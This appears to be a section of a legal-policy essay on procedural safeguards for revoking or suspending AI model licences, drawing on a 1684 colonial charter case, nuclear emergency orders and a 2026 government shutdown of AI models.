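The biggest difference from an AI licence is that the Massachusetts charter had created both a corporation and a government, and annulling it ended both. Bowie would probably think this difference smaller than it looks. He finds "remarkable consistencies" between the corporations of the 1620s and today's, whose workers have often called their employers autocrats. But an AI developer can't tax or imprison anyone. It would survive losing its licence, and most of its customers could buy another model. A somewhat lighter procedure can therefore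 be fair.

The other difference is speed. Some of the Crown's complaints were decades old by 1684, and waiting for a ship to cross the Atlantic would have done no great harm. An AI model might help with an attack within hours of someone bypassing its safeguards. A shutdown can be just as quick. By 12:25 am on 13 June, about seven hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were offline. Unlike the Crown, an AI regulator will sometimes have a good excuse for skipping a hearing.

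### Four procedures compared

The table compares the 1684 writ and the June 2026 letter with the general American rule on licences and with the emergency orders the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue.

| Safeguard | 1684 writ | June 2026 letter | Section 558(c) | Nuclear emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Known from earlier cases | A broad regulation, but no details in the letter | Left to other laws | Listed by Congress, and the order must give reasons |
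| Notice | None that had to reach the holder | Reached the holder, with immediate effect | In writing, beforehand | The order itself |
| Chance to cure | None | Only after the shutdown | Yes, with exceptions for wilful breaches and public safety | Not before the order |
| Lesser remedies | None | None at first, then access for approved users | Not required | The commission can change or suspend a licence instead |
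| Neutral decider | A court under a royal minister | None | Left to other laws | A hearing officer, but the commission can keep the order in force |
| Appeal | Possible in theory | A few narrow kinds of lawsuit | Usually to a federal court | A hearing, then the courts |
| Time limit | None | None | None | None |
| Protection of dependants | A royal promise about private property | None at first | None | They can ask for a hearing, and the commission can keep a plant running |

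Neither the writ nor the letter combined effective notice with a court's involvement. The writ lacked effective notice, and no court was involved in the letter. Section 558(c) has good rules on warnings but leaves most other matters to Congress. The nuclear procedure is the best model for an emergency, though its orders have no end date.

### Grounds fixed in advance

The law should list the grounds for revocation before anyone applies for a licence. Otherwise a developer can't know what to avoid, and a court can't tell whether officials have exceeded their powers. False statements to the regulator and failure to protect model weights from theft are obvious candidates. The list should also include newly discovered dangers, as the nuclear statute does.

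The law would need to word the grounds for revocation carefully. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak" for Fable 5, meaning a single method that gets past its safeguards on a very wide range of requests. But it also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower methods. If so, a law that allowed revocation whenever someone could bypass a safeguard would make every developer's licence revocable from the first day. A better law would name a dangerous ability and state how often a tester must succeed in producing it before the licence can be revoked.

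A regulator could publish what its tests cover and the score needed to pass while keeping the questions secret, as an exam board can. Officials might object that published tests help developers cheat and tell attackers what the government fears. Executive Order 14409 keeps its tests of hacking ability secret, though developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Mayer Brown suggests a similar way to publish criteria under existing law, in which Commerce could list the technical features that concern it, once it knows them, in a holding category of the export-control list.

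Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the administration's unpublished framework. Developers should be able to learn the rules they must follow without waiting for someone else's lawsuit.

### Notice that reaches the holder

Giving notice takes little effort, and it's hard to think of a good argument against requiring it. American courts already require notice "reasonably calculated" to inform the people affected, a standard that Mark and Scher trace to a 1950 Supreme Court case. The two sheriff's returns of 1684 would fall far short of that standard.

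Every licensed developer should name someone who can receive an order at any hour and an engineer authorised to switch off a model. If nobody answers, the regulator could go to the company's cloud provider, so the developer would gain nothing by not responding. The notice should identify the model version, describe the test and give the results. In June 2026 Anthropic had to infer from a report that officials were worried about requests to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

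### Time to fix the problem

Three weeks seems a reasonable time to fix a flaw in an ordinary case. Anthropic trained a new classifier in less time than that in June 2026, though it had an unusually strong incentive to hurry. Because a developer might block only the exact wording in the regulator's report, the regulator should retest with new examples. If the same kind of flaw keeps returning, the regulator shouldn't have to offer another three weeks, or the developer could repeat the process indefinitely.

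Time to cure a breach is useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Wilful breaches are another sensible exception to the cure period, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also makes this exception in its rule on radioactive materials.

### A ladder of penalties

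The City of London's lawyers argued that a court should close an unlawful market rather than destroy the corporation. An AI regulator should likewise have options short of revoking a licence. It could first require a developer to keep better records or block one topic, then limit a model to approved customers, then suspend the model, and finally revoke the licence.

The regulator could also act against an individual. In the nuclear industry, such an order doesn't require a power station to close. In 2020 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Joseph Shea, who worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, to stay out of licensed nuclear work. The NRC said the order took effect immediately because of his broad influence in the organisation and "the deliberate nature of the actions". Shea replied that the staff didn't have adequate evidence of deliberate misconduct.

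However, the law shouldn't make the regulator try every smaller penalty first. Sawyer was right in 1683 that a determined corporation could accept small penalties and carry on as before. If the law required every step in order, a dishonest developer could also spend months arguing that the regulator had missed one. The law should instead require the regulator to explain in writing why a milder penalty wouldn't work.

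### Separating the accuser from the judge

Officials who have publicly accused a company will find it hard to admit a mistake, so someone else should decide the case. The nuclear rules partly do this. When a company asks the presiding officer to lift an emergency order's immediate effect, the commission's staff must respond within five days, according to eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. The company must first produce some evidence that the order is baseless. The staff must then persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports it. The commission confirmed this division of the burden in the Federal Register (2015).

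If the officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that decision is final within the agency. But if the officer decides to lift it, the company stays shut down until the commission itself has considered the matter. This may be tolerable for a reactor, where a mistaken restart could be disastrous, but it is a weakness because the organisation that issued the order makes the final decision on whether it stays in effect.

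An AI tribunal should be able to lift a suspension on its own authority. Its judges should serve fixed terms, and neither the regulator nor a minister should choose who hears a particular case. The main argument against this is that judges know less about AI than the regulator. A technical member would help, as would an independent laboratory that could repeat a disputed test within a day. Repeating the test is also the best protection against an informant with a grudge, because the result shouldn't depend on who made the complaint.

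### Can a developer answer secret evidence?

Some evidence for revoking a licence will come from spies, or would teach readers how to carry out an attack. Officials can't publish it, but the developer can't defend itself without it. One solution is cleared counsel, a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the evidence and argues the developer's case. Lawyers have done this for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and Britain uses "special advocates" in some immigration and terrorism cases.

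Having a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence on a developer's behalf is a limited safeguard, because the lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with the client. The lawyer might read that a model had produced working attack code and have no idea whether the code was any good. At least one of the developer's engineers should therefore get a clearance when the company gets its licence. The judge should also give the company a summary of the evidence that is detailed enough to answer. If the government refuses to provide a summary, it shouldn't be able to use the evidence to extend a suspension beyond the first few days.

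The FRONTIER Act's full disclosure to the developer is fairer, but officials might not act on good intelligence if doing so meant revealing it. Cleared counsel seems a better compromise. Even the four members of Congress who questioned the June letter offered to hear some of the answers in a classified meeting (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### When is it right to act before a hearing?

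The regulator can make two mistakes: it can leave a dangerous model online while everyone waits for a hearing, or shut down a safe one. A rough way to choose is to multiply the chance of each mistake by the harm it would do. The regulator should act first if

p × a × H > (1 − p) × L

where *p* is the chance that the accusation is true, *a* is the chance of a disaster before the hearing if it is true, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *L* is the loss from shutting down a safe model until the hearing.

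Suppose that a hearing would take ten days, officials are 30% likely to be right, and a true accusation would mean a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster during the wait. The shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $20 million a day. Acting first prevents an expected harm of $150 million, and the expected cost of a mistaken shutdown is $140 million. The two are nearly equal, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

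| Change to the assumptions | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of a mistaken shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $140 million | Act first, narrowly |
| Officials are only 10% likely to be right | $50 million | $180 million | Wait |
| The disaster would cost $100 billion | $1.5 billion | $140 million | Act first |
| Other models offer the same help, so a shutdown removes only a fifth of the danger | $30 million | $140 million | Wait |
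| The shutdown would cost $100 million a day | $150 million | $700 million | Wait |
| The hearing takes two days instead of ten | $30 million | $28 million | Act first, narrowly |
| Blocking one topic costs $2 million a day and removes 80% of the danger | $120 million | $14 million | Block the topic |

Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether other models offered the same help. Anthropic said they did. If that is true, the case for acting first is much weaker.

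A quicker hearing cuts the harm from either mistake by four-fifths, so it is worth having whichever side is right. It doesn't change which choice is better in this example, because it reduces both figures by the same proportion. Blocking one topic does far more good relative to the harm it causes than a full shutdown does, which is a practical reason for graduated penalties.

The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the hearing will reach the right answer and ignores what customers lose when the accusation is true. A more serious problem is that it can justify acting on very little evidence if the feared disaster is large enough. If officials put the possible harm at $10 trillion, the formula supports acting even when the chance that they are right is about one in 2,500. The law should therefore also require a minimum amount of evidence, however bad the feared outcome. The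 nuclear rule's "adequate evidence" test does this, at least in principle.

### Emergency suspensions that lapse

An emergency suspension should end automatically unless a judge confirms it within 48 hours, counting weekends, and a tribunal holds a full hearing within two weeks. If the suspension continued until the developer got it lifted, officials could keep a model offline by delaying. The nuclear rules have this fault because they call for a quick hearing but let the presiding officer delay it for good cause while the order stays in force.

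If a suspension expires automatically, a harmful model might return because a judge fell ill or the developer swamped the court with documents. The judge should be able to extend the suspension once, for another 48 hours, if the developer caused the delay. A regulator that can't produce adequate evidence in four days should usually have to let the model return.

### Getting the licence back

Every suspension order should state what the developer must do to end it. After the June letter, Just Security urged Commerce to publish the steps that would remove the threat. In a new kind of emergency, officials may not know what would solve the problem, but they can set a provisional test and revise it as they learn more.

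The criteria for lifting a suspension should concern only the danger that led to it. Anthropic's promises in June 2026 went well beyond fixing the reported flaw. They may be good policy, but Congress should require them of every large developer or of none. If officials can add demands while a company is losing money every day, they have a reason to suspend models more often.

### Should the licence expire?

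Fixed terms have the weakest case of these safeguards. They let the state update its rules without proving that anyone has done wrong, and some technical designs include them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips might have to install new software every three months or stop working, and that this period could be shortened if necessary. But a company that had to reapply for its legal licence every three months would always be trying to please the licensing authority.

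Licensing also raises a free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. On that view, it would be hard to defend ending a licence because an official hadn't responded. Section 558(c) already keeps a licence in force while a timely renewal application is pending, and an AI law should do the same.

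A licence term of about five years would keep most of the benefits, provided the holder has a right to renewal unless the regulator proves a listed ground for refusing it. The regulator could still change the safety conditions during the term after giving notice. Short terms are much more important for emergency orders than for licences.

### One case on two tracks

Suppose a developer called Alder has a five-year licence for a model with ten million users. On 6 March 2028, a rival reports a way to make the model answer questions about dangerous viruses. The regulator repeats the test and gets its results on 9 March. The next step depends on how dangerous the answers are.

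| Stage | Ordinary track | Emergency track |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The answers add little to a textbook | The answers would help an amateur, and the method is already online |
| First step | 10 March: a written notice gives Alder 21 days to fix the flaw or dispute it | 9 March, 2 pm: Alder's agent receives a suspension order with reasons |
| The model | Stays online | Goes offline by 6 pm, except for a version that only reads hospital scans |
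| First decision | 31 March: Alder's fix fails a new test. 4 April: the regulator orders it to block the topic | 11 March, 2 pm: a judge finds adequate evidence, so the suspension continues |
| Full hearing | 2 May: tests show that Alder has ignored the order. 23 May: the tribunal suspends the model for up to 60 days | 23 March: the tribunal confirms the suspension for up to 30 days |
| Return | 13 June: a fix passes. 14 June: the model returns | 12 April: a fix passes. 13 April: the model returns |

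On the ordinary track, the model goes offline 78 days after the rival's report, and only because Alder ignored an order. On the emergency track, it takes three days. Alder keeps its licence in both cases. The tribunal would revoke it only for conduct such as lying about the fix or continuing to defy the order after the suspension.

The emergency track also limits the damage from a mistake. If the regulator had tested an old version of the model, Alder's engineer could point this out on 10 March, and the judge would lift the suspension the next day. Under the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, Alder might wait a month for a decision.

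Somebody still has to bear the loss from those two days. Mark and Scher note that the Constitution's Takings Clause may require the government to compensate a developer for restricting a model, though they don't analyse the point. If the state had to pay for every suspension it later lifted, officials might be afraid to act. A fair compromise would be to pay only when a judge finds that the evidence was never adequate.

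### Would governments use the power against their opponents?

Officials could revoke a licence to punish a company whose opinions they dislike. In its March 2026 lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, Anthropic said the government had retaliated against it "for adhering to its protected viewpoint" (quoted in OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). One court later agreed, though another upheld a related designation. Transformer suspects that the June shutdown was also retaliation. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues more broadly that the administration prefers wide executive discretion to ordinary rules.

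All of this happened without a licensing law, however. The government used procurement and export-control powers that Congress had created for other purposes, so it could still punish a developer even if Congress refused to create an AI licence. A well-designed statute could reduce that danger by requiring the government to give its reasons and present evidence to a judge.

But it would do so only if it replaced the older powers. If both are available, an official with a weak case will use an export letter, which has almost no safeguards, instead of a licensing law with many. Congress would have to stop Commerce from using export controls to shut down a model inside the United States, whatever reason it gave. The FRONTIER Act's limit is too narrow to do this.

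Safeguards depend on the people who run them, and a president could try to fill the tribunal with allies, as Charles II did with his courts. Good procedure can make abuse slower and easier to see, but can't prevent it. Publishing every suspension order would help, because rivals and journalists could check whether the regulator had treated similar models alike. The remaining risk of abuse is a good reason to require licences only for the most dangerous activities, and probably a good reason not to create them at all in a country whose courts can't rule against the government.

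### Would anyone dare to revoke a big developer's licence?

The opposite worry is that the state will never revoke a licence, because too many people depend on the biggest developers. The Pentagon's behaviour suggests as much. According to the Gulf Times, the US military was using Claude, including during strikes on Iran, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had praised Claude as "exquisite" technology.

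Good figures on how often regulators revoke major licences are hard to find, but the nuclear record suggests that they rarely do so when the public needs the service. In November 1989, thirty-five years after the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC wrote that it had never used its power to keep a plant running after revoking the licence, and that nobody had set aside money to pay the owners. This doesn't rule out earlier revocations, but it means the commission had never had to take over a plant the public depended on. At the Peach Bottom plant, it used a long shutdown instead of revoking the licence.

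The June 2026 directive that cut off access to Fable 5 was an easy case, because the model had been available for only about three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. Even so, Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Legion, a legal-technology company, complained that each day of the directive disrupted its product and operations. Legion may have exaggerated, as people who sue often do. A model that hospitals and banks had used for three years would be far harder to switch off.

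If smaller penalties work, as they did at Peach Bottom, a regulator should hardly ever need to revoke a licence, so rare revocation isn't necessarily a sign of failure. But the threat must be believable, so the state should prepare in advance for losing a large developer. Important customers could keep a second supplier ready, and the regulator could withdraw a model in stages. Congress could also adapt for AI the power to run a nuclear plant after its licence is revoked, but this time it would have to provide the money, and the government would need the developer's engineers to keep the model working.

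The sceptics are probably right that no government would revoke the whole licence of a developer that the army, hospitals and banks all use. The best time to refuse permission is therefore before a model's release, when nobody yet depends on it.

Both worries can be justified, since a government might punish a company it dislikes and spare a worse one that it needs. Limiting the regulator's power would not stop it from sparing the worse company. One remedy would be to let outsiders ask the tribunal to order an investigation when the regulator ignores good evidence of a breach. Scire facias allowed something similar when the city of Rochester used the Crown's name to attack a neighbour's market. Rivals would be tempted to file complaints just to cause trouble, so the tribunal should require a test that its own laboratory can repeat and make anyone who files a baseless complaint pay the costs.
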